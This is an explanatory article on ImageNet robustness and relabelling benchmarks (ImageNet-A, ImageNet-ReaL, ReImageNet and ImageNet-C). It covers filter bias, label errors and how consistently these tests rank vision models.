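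Something close to this happened with real models. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Both scored 75.75% on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A the ResNet-50 scored 0.21% and the transformer 9.64%. The transformer may well have real advantages on such pictures, but the ResNet-50 scored higher on ObjectNet, by 36.18% to 30.89%. ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses, and nobody used a model to filter its pictures.

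A newly trained ResNet-50 gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from the filter. Hendrycks and colleagues trained one from scratch, and it scored 2.17%, which closes only a small part of the gap to the transformer. But the new network has the same design and training data as the networks in the filter, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes, and this comparison can't remove the filter's whole effect.

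Taesiri and colleagues also used a different filter to build ImageNet-Hard. They took pictures from seven existing ImageNet-style test sets and kept only those that a CLIP model got wrong under 324 different croppings. After people removed doubtful labels, 10,980 pictures were left. The CLIP model scored 1.86% on them, while AlexNet scored 7.34% and ResNet-50 scored 14.74%. CLIP beats AlexNet by 19 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and by about 70 on ImageNet-A. A second CLIP model, which differs mainly in taking larger pictures, scored only 2.02% on ImageNet-Hard, although it was not used in the filtering.

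*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the effect in more detail by filtering four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score, but the ranking of the models changed with the filter, and models built on the same pretrained base as the filter lost the most. The filters also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed. The students' selection by hand largely protects ImageNet-A against this last problem.

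*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, November 2026) proves a general version of the result for panels of models, where a question stays in the test if too few panel members solve it. Replacing one member with an outside model changes the outcome only for questions where one result decides whether the question stays and the two models' results differ. Of these questions, the original member's presence keeps the ones it fails and removes the ones it solves. Being on the panel can therefore never raise a model's score, as long as the same answers are used to select the questions and to score the model. On a coding benchmark, the average penalty for being on the panel was 4.07 points with eight members and 0.39 points with 96. ImageNet-A's panel consisted of two ResNet-50s.

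In the same study, models related to the panel members lost much less than the panel members themselves. When four of the eight panel models came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel. The study tested language models writing code, so the figure may be quite different for image networks. The near-zero score of the second CLIP model suggests that a model closely related to the one used as the filter can lose almost as much as the filter model itself.

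### The bend at ResNet-50

Taori and colleagues plotted models' ImageNet-A scores against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes. For most natural distribution shifts, such a plot is close to a straight line. For ImageNet-A, it bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary pictures. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on those pictures score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, every additional point on ordinary pictures comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

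Simple arithmetic can account for much of this steepness. Suppose a classifier gets at least 90% of the ordinary pictures right, so its failures make up at most a tenth of them. If a better model keeps all these successes and gains one point overall, it must have solved at least a tenth of the failures. On a test set made up only of those failures, it would gain at least 10 points. ImageNet-A's pictures come from other websites, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it gives the right order of magnitude without assuming that the better model is robust in any special way.

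Taesiri and colleagues' results show both sides of the bend:

| Model | ImageNet, 1,000 classes (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 1.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45 | 1.37 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 2.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 0.21 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 9.64 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.69 | 7.01 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.49 | 33.99 |
| MaxViT-T | 83.49 | 36.00 |

The ImageNet-A ranking of the first four models doesn't show which are better. AlexNet scores higher than ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 beats it by 13 points on ImageNet, and the ResNet-50 comes last because the pictures were filtered using networks like it. ImageNet-A is unsuitable for comparing small or old models.

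Further down the table, from EfficientNet-B0 to ConvNeXt-Base, ImageNet accuracy rises by 5.8 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 27. Most models that improve this much on ImageNet also improve a great deal on ImageNet-A, so a paper that reported only the ImageNet-A gain could give an exaggerated impression of robustness. It is more useful to compare the ImageNet-A scores of models with the same ImageNet accuracy. MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-Base are one such pair, and they differ by only two points on ImageNet-A.

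Taori and colleagues concluded that adversarial filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. On unfiltered natural shifts, models lose less accuracy at first, but later models regain it slowly. On ImageNet-A, the initial loss was very large, but later models recovered quickly. They point to the same pattern in Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. When Swag was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

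### Small objects and busy backgrounds

Quick recovery is easier to understand if many of the pictures are hard for a fairly simple reason. Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A are often small, with cluttered or unusual surroundings. For example, some of its stingrays lie on the shore, while ImageNet's are mostly in water. They also mapped which regions of 100 random pictures most influenced a network's answer. Judging by eye, they found that those regions did not overlap the object in about 70% of the misclassified pictures.

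They then had ten volunteers draw a box around the object in every picture and crop away the rest. Along the way they removed 127 pictures that showed objects of several classes or that the volunteers could not recognise even when they knew the label. Every network they tested did much better on the crops:

| Model | Whole picture (%) | Cropped to the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 25.17 |
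| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73 | 59.63 |

AdvProp is a training method that uses altered pictures as additional examples. The first row slightly overstates its benefit, because the filter makes ResNet-50 start at exactly zero, and almost any change to the pictures would lead it to classify a few correctly. The other networks were not used in the filtering and still gained between 11 and 29 points.

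Cropping removes the surroundings and, once the crop is resized to fit the network's input, also enlarges the object. Li and colleagues separated these effects by feeding ResNet-50 crops at roughly the object's original size. Accuracy was 16.94%, so they attribute about 17 points to removing the background and the remaining 8 to enlarging the object. In 13% of the pictures, the object is at most 28 pixels long when the whole picture is shrunk to the usual 224 by 224 pixels.

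The 17 points may overstate the role of misleading backgrounds. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) reports that a ResNet-50 gained only 2.8 points when everything except the foreground was removed from each picture. One possible reason for the smaller gain is that a network trained on whole photographs recognises cut-out objects less well. Another is that a tight crop makes the object fill the frame, even without enlarging it, while removing the background leaves it as small in the frame as before. If the second reason is right, the framing of the object harms accuracy more than the contents of the background do.

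Taesiri and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging each picture and keeping only the centre. This worked without locating the object first, because objects in ImageNet-A tend to be in the middle. They measured this *centre bias* by trying crops at nine positions and many scales, counting a picture as solved at a position if any scale worked there. The centre beat the worst other position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, compared with one to five points on ImageNet and two other test sets.

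For 66.68% of the pictures, at least one of the 324 combinations of position and scale led ResNet-50 to the right answer. This is weak evidence that the network could recognise most of the objects all along, because 324 random guesses, if varied enough, would cover all 200 possible answers. A better figure is the 55.68% that ResNet-50 reached with the 36 most useful crops, where random guessing would reach 18%. Even this is optimistic, since Taesiri and colleagues picked the 36 crops by checking which ones gave right answers on the same pictures.

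A gain on ImageNet-A can therefore come from handling small, central objects better, without any new ability to recognise odd shapes or poses. Taesiri and colleagues make the same point. They raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.64% to 24.69% without retraining it, by taking the most confident answer over many zoomed-in crops. But framing does not explain every error. Even with a hand-drawn box, the best network in Li and colleagues' test was wrong about 40% of the time. Zooming towards the centre also made CLIP less accurate, perhaps because CLIP already handles small objects well or because it relies on some of the surroundings.

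### Do all networks share these failures?

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from ImageNet-A that networks share weaknesses. The pictures were chosen using ResNet-50, but networks that played no part in the selection also misclassified most of them. DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, scored 2.16%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1k, did far better but still scored only 28.2%. This overlap is notable because, in language research, examples that defeat one model often fail to defeat others, even weaker ones.

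The low scores of older networks are weak evidence that networks share weaknesses. AlexNet makes far more mistakes on ordinary pictures than ResNet-50 does, so one would expect it to struggle with pictures that ResNet-50 got badly wrong. DeiT-base is a better test because it is a stronger model with a different design. Its result suggests that the filter found more than the quirks of two particular networks.

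However, all these networks learned from the same ImageNet training images. The CLIP model that Taesiri and colleagues tested did not, and although it was slightly worse than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 75.03%, it scored 71.28% on ImageNet-A. Many of the shared failures thus seem specific to networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP may also have had an advantage because its training pictures came from the same kinds of websites as ImageNet-A's, a risk that Li and colleagues raise for all models trained on additional internet data.

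ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen to defeat two ResNet-50s trained in the usual way for 2019. A ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe scored 16.62% in Taesiri and colleagues' tests, against 0.21% for the older version, so the failures depend on training and not just on the architecture.

A network also could not solve ImageNet-A by learning a single trick. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of the pictures, and it still scored below 2% on the other 20%. This fits their limit of 15 pictures per confusion, which they set to keep the mistakes varied.

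### Scores since 2020

Networks trained only on ImageNet made steady progress. In 2021, Li and colleagues combined EfficientNet-B7 with a system that first finds the objects in a picture. They reached 53.95%, which they believed was a record for networks trained only on ImageNet.

Models with more training data had already scored higher. EfficientNet-L2, a very large related model that was also trained on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, reached 83.7% in 2020, about six points below the students' estimated 90%. It got only about 1,200 pictures wrong, so the 127 that Li and colleagues discarded begin to matter when comparing models at this level.

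In 2023, Taesiri and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 71.28% to 78.25% by taking its most confident answer over ten ordinary crops of each picture. CLIP classified 97.16% of the pictures correctly from at least one of the 36 most useful crops.

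## What does ImageNet-ReaL measure, if the pictures are unchanged?

ImageNet-ReaL uses the ordinary validation pictures, but a model's answers are scored against labels that human raters accepted. A ReaL score is therefore most informative alongside the model's accuracy on the original labels. If both scores rise from one model to the next, the newer model is probably better at recognising what the pictures show. If only the original score rises, the newer model may just be better at predicting which label ImageNet's organisers attached to each picture.

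### Three faults in the original labels

Beyer and colleagues designed ReaL to correct three faults.

Many ImageNet pictures show several objects but have only one label. One picture labelled "hammer" also contains a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to pick the main object in 2,156 pictures that contained several, and in 650 of those pictures most people chose something other than the ImageNet label.

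Some labels are wrong because workers judged them in isolation. A worker may accept "quill" for a feather boa without knowing that "feather boa" is also a class, or accept "passenger car" for a school bus. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original task with several candidate labels per picture, shown one at a time. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers approved another label at least as often as the official one. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates together and had to choose.

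A few classes are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database of English words, which defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight. Kisel and colleagues reported in 2024 that this meaning got lost during data collection, and both classes now contain sunglasses. Tsipras and colleagues found that none of the models they examined did much better than chance at telling apart the two classes in each of the most confusing pairs.

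### Making the new labels

Untrained raters can't choose among 1,000 classes, so Beyer and colleagues used models to draw up a list of candidate labels for each picture. They began with 19 models and listed each model's top prediction, any other class it scored unusually highly, and the original label. This gave about 13 candidates per picture.

To shorten the lists, Beyer and colleagues had five computer vision experts label 256 pictures. They then looked for a smaller group of models whose proposals included at least 97% of the experts' labels and as few wrong labels as possible. They chose six models, which together proposed an average of 7.4 labels per picture. These proposals included 97.1% of the experts' labels, but only 28.3% of the proposals were right.

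For 25,111 pictures, all six models agreed with the original label, and Beyer and colleagues kept it without review. They sent the other 24,889 to raters on a crowdsourcing platform. Each rater saw a picture with up to eight candidate labels and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each one, using "yes" or "no" when they were 95% sure. Five raters judged each candidate.

Raters differ in how careful they are, so Beyer and colleagues combined the votes using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It gives each rater r two unknown error rates, one for labels that are right and one for labels that are wrong. If the raters err independently, then:

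odds that a label is right = prior odds × Πᵣ [ P(vote of r | label right) / P(vote of r | label wrong) ]

If a careful rater says "yes" to 80% of right labels and 5% of wrong ones, a "yes" from that rater multiplies the odds that a label is right by 16. A "yes" from a generous rater, who accepts 90% of right labels and 45% of wrong ones, only doubles them. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the Dawid-Skene method starts with a rough guess about which labels are right, uses it to estimate the raters' error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. Beyer and colleagues also tried a simple majority vote, which did worse. Judged against the experts, 90.8% of the labels it kept were right, but it found only 71.8% of the right labels.

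For pictures of animals, Beyer and colleagues counted the original label as a sixth vote, because most people can't tell similar species apart and the original labels partly reflect expert websites.

The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. Beyer and colleagues dropped the remaining 3,163 pictures because none of their candidate labels survived.

### Scoring against a set of labels

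Let Lᵢ be the set of accepted labels for picture xᵢ, and let f(xᵢ) be the model's top answer. Then:

ReaL accuracy = (number of pictures for which f(xᵢ) is in Lᵢ) / 46,837

ImageNet-ReaL gives a model full credit for naming any accepted object and nothing extra for recognising the others. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) propose a more demanding score, which checks the model's top k answers when a picture has k valid labels. On the second ImageNet test set, built by Recht and colleagues, top-1 accuracy is 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. Under the new score, this gap shrank substantially across 315 models. The second set contains more pictures with several valid labels, so some of the apparent failure to generalise to new pictures came from the labels.

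Beyer and colleagues also checked models' second and third answers. These were much less accurate than the first, but models with better first answers tended to do better on the others. ReaL accuracy is therefore a reasonable shortcut for comparing models, although it doesn't show how much of a scene a model recognises.

### Smaller gains on the new labels

Almost every model scores higher on ReaL than on the original labels, because more answers count as correct. The two scores rise together, but ReaL rises more slowly among stronger models. Beyer and colleagues sorted their models by original accuracy and fitted a straight line to each half. Each additional point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half.

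| | Original labels (%) | ReaL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.36 | 62.88 |
| VGG-16 | 71.56 | 79.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.10 | 82.94 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.24 | 84.79 |
| BiT-L | 87.55 | 90.54 |
| Noisy Student | 88.38 | 90.55 |
| The original labels themselves | 100 | 90.02 |

BiT-L and Noisy Student, two of the strongest models of 2020, were both trained on large amounts of data outside ImageNet. Noisy Student beats BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on ReaL.

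The tendency of gains to shrink as scores approach 100% explains only part of the change. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, the error rate fell by 16% of its earlier value on the original labels and by 19% on ReaL. From ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, it fell by 47% on the original labels but only 38% on ReaL.

The last row of the table treats the original labels as a model's answers. Raters accepted them for 90.02% of the pictures, less often than they accepted the answers of BiT-L or Noisy Student. By 2020, the best models described the validation pictures slightly better than the original labels did. The comparison looks fair to the original labels, since they were always among the candidates. Noisy Student did not propose candidates, so raters may never have seen some of its answers.

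### Predicting the search term

Why would a model's original score rise faster than its ReaL score? Beyer and colleagues suspected that models had learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. They tested this by comparing models with an imaginary classifier that knows every accepted label for a picture and picks one at random. If class k has nₖ pictures, the expected accuracy of this classifier on the original labels is:

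random-choice accuracy for class k = (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ 1/|Lᵢ|

Here |Lᵢ| is the number of accepted labels for picture i, and the sum covers only pictures whose original label is among them. If the pictures contained no clues about which accepted label ImageNet had chosen, no model could be expected to do better than this.

Pictures of desktop computers nearly always show other ImageNet objects. A monitor appears in 87% of them and a keyboard in 78%, so choosing at random among the objects shown would match the original label only 29.9% of the time. The Noisy Student model matched it 71.1% of the time. The best models generally beat random choice across 253 classes with this kind of ambiguity.

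This doesn't yet prove that the models exploit quirks of the labelling, because the desktop computer may usually be the most prominent object, which would be a sensible reason to name it. Tsipras and colleagues provide a better test, because they know which object people consider the main one. Even when the ImageNet label was for a different object, models predicted that label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. For example, many pictures in the class "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet. But pickelhaubes are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform", so a model that has learned this will predict "pickelhaube" whenever a picture contains one.

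The habit also predates the models of 2020. VGG-16, from 2014, matched the label "desktop computer" 60.0% of the time, twice as often as random choice would. But on "muzzle", "cucumber" and "swing" it did worse than random choice, while Noisy Student did much better. Some of Noisy Student's advantage on these classes must come from better recognition, since a model has to recognise the objects before it can choose among their labels. Comparing with random choice can't separate recognition from the habit, so the ReaL score is useful too.

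### When longer training makes ReaL worse

A network trained on the same mislabelled pictures often enough may start to memorise their labels. Beyer and colleagues tested this by training networks for 90, 270 and 900 epochs (passes through the training pictures). They also trained a ResNet-50 on a cleaned training set. To clean it, they trained BiT-L on nine tenths of the pictures and used it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth, repeated this for each tenth, and removed the roughly 10% of pictures whose label differed from the prediction. The ResNet-50 also treated each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it could learn that a picture contains several objects.

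| | 90 epochs | 270 epochs | 900 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original labels (%) | 76.0 | 76.9 | 75.9 |
| ResNet-50, ReaL (%) | 82.5 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-152, original labels (%) | 78.0 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| ResNet-152, ReaL (%) | 84.1 | 83.8 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-50 with both changes, original labels (%) | 76.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-50 with both changes, ReaL (%) | 83.1 | 84.3 | 84.1 |

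The ordinary ResNet-50 matched the original labels almost as often after 900 epochs as after 90, but it less often named an object accepted under the ReaL labels, so its ReaL score was 0.9 points lower. For ResNet-152, the two scores moved in opposite directions between 90 and 270 epochs.

These differences are small, and each figure is the median of only three runs, but the pattern is consistent. Between 90 and 900 epochs, ReaL accuracy fell by 0.8 or 0.9 points more than original accuracy for ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. With the cleaned data and the yes-or-no questions, 900 epochs gave better results than 90 on both sets of labels, which supports the idea that faulty training labels caused the decline.

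In 2020, ReaL mostly changed the size of the gaps between models and rarely changed which model came out ahead. Among the 29 individual models that Beyer and colleagues list, only two pairs changed places. In one of them, SimCLR, a self-supervised model, beat ResNet-50 on the original labels by 76.56% to 76.10% but lost on ReaL by 82.82% to 82.94%. The ReaL gap is about 56 pictures, so it is effectively a tie.

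ReaL is therefore best suited to testing whether a gain on ImageNet comes from fitting quirks in how its images were labelled. Suppose a model learns to predict "desktop computer" instead of "monitor" for an image originally labelled "desktop computer". Its score on the original labels rises, but its ReaL score doesn't change if raters accepted both answers. Learning to recognise a monitor it used to miss can raise both scores.

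### What the ReaL labels miss

The raters could accept only labels that a model or ImageNet had proposed, and nobody checked the 25,111 pictures on which the six models agreed with the original label. All six had learned from ImageNet's training labels, so they may have shared some of the mistakes in those labels.

The raters weren't experts either. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues had an expert check four classes from the weasel family. Only one of the 50 validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" showed that species, and most of the others showed domestic ferrets. For animals, the original label gets an extra vote, which helps when that label is right but would tend to preserve mistakes like these. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that, for classes non-experts can't tell apart, ReaL is only about as reliable as the original labels.

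ReaL also counts a prediction as correct however small the accepted object is. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a model would name the object a user cares about.

Finally, the best models' ReaL scores have little room to rise. Noisy Student reached 90.55% in 2020, and EVA-02, a later vision transformer, scores only 91.39%. When Beyer and colleagues showed people the answers that ReaL counted as mistakes, some turned out to be correct and others were impossible to judge. A half-point gain among these top scores could therefore come from better recognition or from matching errors in ReaL's labels.

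Other attempts to correct ImageNet show how hard the task is. By 2024, 57% of the validation pictures had been checked in more than one study, but Kisel and colleagues found that the studies' labels agreed for only 33% of the whole set. The studies had used different methods and different interpretations of the classes.

### ReImageNet, the full relabelling of 2026

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, which contains new labels for all 50,000 validation pictures. The researchers recruited and trained seven annotators, who drew a box around every object they noticed on first viewing a picture. The annotators worked on groups of related classes and studied the pictures in each class before writing its definition. They could see models' suggestions but didn't have to choose from them.

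The results show how common the faults are:

- About 12% of the original labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8% of pictures that contain no object from any ImageNet class. In the other 8.3%, an ImageNet class is present but the label names a different one.
- 33.3% of the pictures have several valid labels. Volkov and colleagues put the figure for ReaL at only 14.9%.

Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others took research to correct. The team changed "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

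ReaL and ReImageNet often disagree about which labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found that they agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the pictures. ReaL rejects 7,456 of the labels compared, but ReImageNet rejects only 3,008 of those. ReImageNet also rejects 2,402 labels that ReaL accepts. If ReImageNet is right, most of ReaL's rejections are mistaken, and ReaL misses over 40% of the wrong labels. ReaL can still be useful for comparing models on average, but it is unreliable for judging whether a particular picture has the right label.

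### Who benefits from better labels

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the old and new labels, leaving out pictures with no valid class. They treated duplicate classes as equivalent in both cases. These are seven of the ten:

| Model | Type | Original labels (%) | ReImageNet (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54 | 77.64 | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95 | 77.04 | +6.09 |
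| SigLIP2-g | image-text model | 86.74 | 88.99 | +2.25 |
| DINOv3 | self-supervised | 86.49 | 87.69 | +1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07 | 88.23 | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82 | 90.52 | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33 | 91.38 | +0.05 |

EfficientNetV2 is 0.33 points ahead of SigLIP2-g on the original labels and 0.76 points behind on the new ones. The models whose scores rise least with the new labels are those that learned from ImageNet's labels. Weaker models have more errors that the new labels could count as correct. This may explain some of the pattern, but it explains little of the difference between EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP2-g, which have almost the same score on the original labels.

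The pictures with a single new label offer a better test. When that label matches the original, EVA-02 is right on 96.91% and GPT-5.4 on 80.92%. When it differs, GPT-5.4 does better, at 46.11% to EVA-02's 35.58%. This reversal is hard to explain by difficulty alone, but we would expect it if EVA-02 had learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's mistakes.

However, the new labels may favour certain models. The annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, an image-text model, and later from multimodal language models, which Volkov and colleagues say may have influenced their decisions. An earlier study by the same group shows how large the effect could be. In March 2026, Kisel and colleagues relabelled 625 classes, then asked annotators to reconsider pictures on which the new label contradicted the old one. The annotators saw both labels and the answers from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 in random order, without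 being told the source of any of them. On the pictures with one new label, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators rose from 34% to 55% after they reconsidered. Some of the rise must reflect real corrections, since the annotators often judged that they had been wrong the first time, but a model also has an advantage if annotators see its answers before they decide.

The partial study found much the same pattern as the full one. It covered 31,250 pictures and left out most wild animals that are hard to tell apart. GPT-4o gained 6.0 points, EVA-02 lost 0.1, and EfficientNetV2 fell from third place to fifth. The partial study's percentages can't be compared directly with ReImageNet's, because Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct when a picture had no valid class. Without those pictures, GPT-4o's score on the new labels would be 81.6% instead of 82.4%.

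ReImageNet accepts any valid label, so it is as permissive as ReaL. To avoid this, Volkov and colleagues used the boxes to make 38,628 crops that each contain exactly one annotated object. On these crops SigLIP2-g scored 78.87% and EVA-02 77.81%, although EVA-02 was ahead on whole pictures. The crops are a stricter test of naming a particular object, but they also remove context that the models learned to use.

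### How many labels are wrong in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C?

ImageNet-C uses the original labels. If about 6,000 of those 50,000 labels are wrong, roughly 450,000 of ImageNet-C's 3.75 million pictures are also mislabelled.

ImageNet-A has its own photographs, and nobody has relabelled all of them. Volkov and colleagues instead estimated its errors from the answers of GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes. They first took ordinary ImageNet pictures from ImageNet-A's 200 classes on which the two models agreed. Judged by ReImageNet, the shared answer was wrong for 2.57% of these pictures. On ImageNet-A, the models agreed on 3,541 of the 7,500 pictures, and the shared answer contradicted the official label for 14.80% of them. If the models' own mistakes still account for 2.57 points, the labels are to blame for the rest:

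(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433 pictures

That is 5.8% of ImageNet-A. Volkov and colleagues call it a lower bound because it leaves out wrong labels on pictures where the two models disagree.

The bound depends on two agreeing models being wrong no more often on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet. This is doubtful, since ImageNet-A's pictures were chosen for being hard to classify. If the models shared a wrong answer on 8% of the pictures instead of 2.57%, the estimate would drop to about 240. The scoring also differs, because ReImageNet accepts any object in view while ImageNet-A has one label per picture. A shared answer that names a second object would therefore count as a labelling error. The students' preference for pictures of a single class should limit this problem.

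In Guo's direct check of the labels, one annotator judged 200 ImageNet-A pictures without seeing any model's answers and reached a decision on 140 of them. Of those, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%). In ImageNet itself, 6.5% of the labels for ImageNet-A's 200 classes are wrong. That rate lies within the interval, so Guo found no measurable excess of errors in ImageNet-A. The evidence is thin, because the annotator couldn't decide on 60 pictures and had missed 4 of 14 wrong labels in a test with known answers.

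ImageNet-A would probably have many more wrong labels if students had not selected its pictures by hand. When Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet pictures from the same classes, 24.1% of the pictures that passed had wrong labels. The filter keeps pictures where a model's prediction doesn't match the label, including those where the model is right and the label is wrong.

Wrong labels matter more as scores rise. The best of Guo's 103 models scored 91.5% on a sample of 600 ImageNet-A pictures. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, they could account for most of the model's errors.

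## How often do the three tests rank the same models differently?

The three tests often rank models of similar strength differently, but they rarely do so when one model is much stronger than the other. The best evidence is a single table in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which gives results for nine large image models tested on ImageNet-ReaL, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C using the same procedure. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, all three tests rank 25 in the same order and differ on the other 11.

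### Nine models, one procedure

Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe for each model on the ImageNet-1k training pictures. They tried 30 combinations of training settings per model and kept the one with the best accuracy on the original validation labels. They then ran the finished classifier on the other test sets without further training. They chose picture sizes that gave every model 1,024 patches per picture. Their ImageNet-C score is the standard mCE, so lower is better.

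The numbers in brackets are ranks:

| Model | Learned from | Original labels (%) | ReaL (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | pictures and text | 89.1 | 90.5 (1) | 84.6 (3) | 30.0 (6) |
| PEcore | pictures and text | 89.3 | 90.4 (2.5) | 89.0 (1) | 22.7 (2) |
| DINOv3 | pictures alone | 88.4 | 90.4 (2.5) | 86.9 (2) | 19.6 (1) |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | other models | 88.0 | 90.3 (4) | 81.3 (6) | 27.1 (4) |
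| DINOv2 | pictures alone | 87.3 | 89.9 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 24.1 (3) |
| AIMv2 | pictures and text | 87.9 | 89.7 (6) | 74.5 (7) | 29.5 (5) |
| EVA-CLIP | pictures and text | 87.9 | 89.5 (7) | 81.6 (5) | 33.0 (8) |
| Franca | pictures alone | 84.8 | 89.2 (8) | 56.5 (9) | 40.0 (9) |
| Web-DINO | pictures alone | 85.9 | 88.6 (9) | 71.6 (8) | 31.2 (7) |

A different model in the table does best on each test: SigLIP 2 on ReaL, PEcore on ImageNet-A and DINOv3 on ImageNet-C.

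The largest reversal is between two self-supervised models, Franca and Web-DINO. Franca is 0.6 points ahead on ReaL but 15.1 points behind on ImageNet-A, and its mCE on ImageNet-C is 8.8 points worse. Web-DINO also leads by 1.1 points on the original labels, so the two models rank differently under the two sets of labels for the same pictures.

SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 by 0.6 points on ImageNet-ReaL and 2.9 on ImageNet-A, but DINOv2's mCE on ImageNet-C is better by 5.9 points. Someone could reasonably choose SigLIP 2 for clean photographs and DINOv2 for noisy or blurred ones.

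All nine classifiers in the table learned from ImageNet's labels through the linear probe, even the image-text models, which can classify images without one. The rankings might change if those models used only the class names. Siméoni and colleagues also developed DINOv3, though they gave every model the same probe and the same search for good settings.

### Measuring the agreement

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It uses only the ranks, so it doesn't matter that ReaL is a percentage and mCE is a ratio to AlexNet's errors. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's ranks on the two tests, and n is the number of models, then:

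ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tied models share the average of their ranks, and the formula is then a close approximation.

On ReaL and ImageNet-A, for example, SigLIP 2 ranks first and third, which contributes 2² = 4 to the sum. The nine models together contribute 18.5, so ρ = 1 − 111/720, or about 0.85. These are the results for each pair of tests, calculated from the table:

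| Tests compared | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL and ImageNet-A | 0.85 | 6 of 35 |
| ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C | 0.75 | 7 of 36 |
| ReaL and ImageNet-C | 0.68 | 8 of 35 |

(PEcore and DINOv3 tie on ReaL, so comparisons with ReaL have one pair fewer.)

Two rankings with a correlation of 0.85 still put about one pair of models in six in the opposite order. ImageNet-C also agrees least with ordinary accuracy. Its rank correlation with accuracy on the original labels is 0.63, compared with 0.85 for ImageNet-A and 0.90 for ReaL.

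The three tests disagree mostly about the order of models of similar strength. If we split the models into the top five and bottom four on ReaL, all three tests agree on 18 of the 20 pairs with one model from each group. They agree on only 4 of the 10 pairs within the top five and 3 of the 6 within the bottom four. Despite the disagreements within the top five, PEcore and DINOv3 are in the top three on every test.

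Nine models from one paper are a small sample. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.68 runs from about 0 to 0.93, and the interval for 0.85 runs from about 0.4 to 0.97, so we can't tell from the table which two tests agree most. Removing just one model, SigLIP 2, also raises the correlation between ReaL and ImageNet-C from 0.68 to 0.90.

### Which differences could be chance?

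A score would change a little if someone collected a new set of test pictures in the same way. For a model with true accuracy p and a test of n pictures, about 95% of such scores would fall within this distance of p:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error is 0.27 percentage points for a model with 90% accuracy on ReaL's 46,837 pictures, and 0.81 points for one with 85% accuracy on ImageNet-A's 7,500 pictures. The margin for the difference between two models is larger because both scores vary. If their errors were independent, the ReaL margin would grow by a factor of √2, to 0.38 points.

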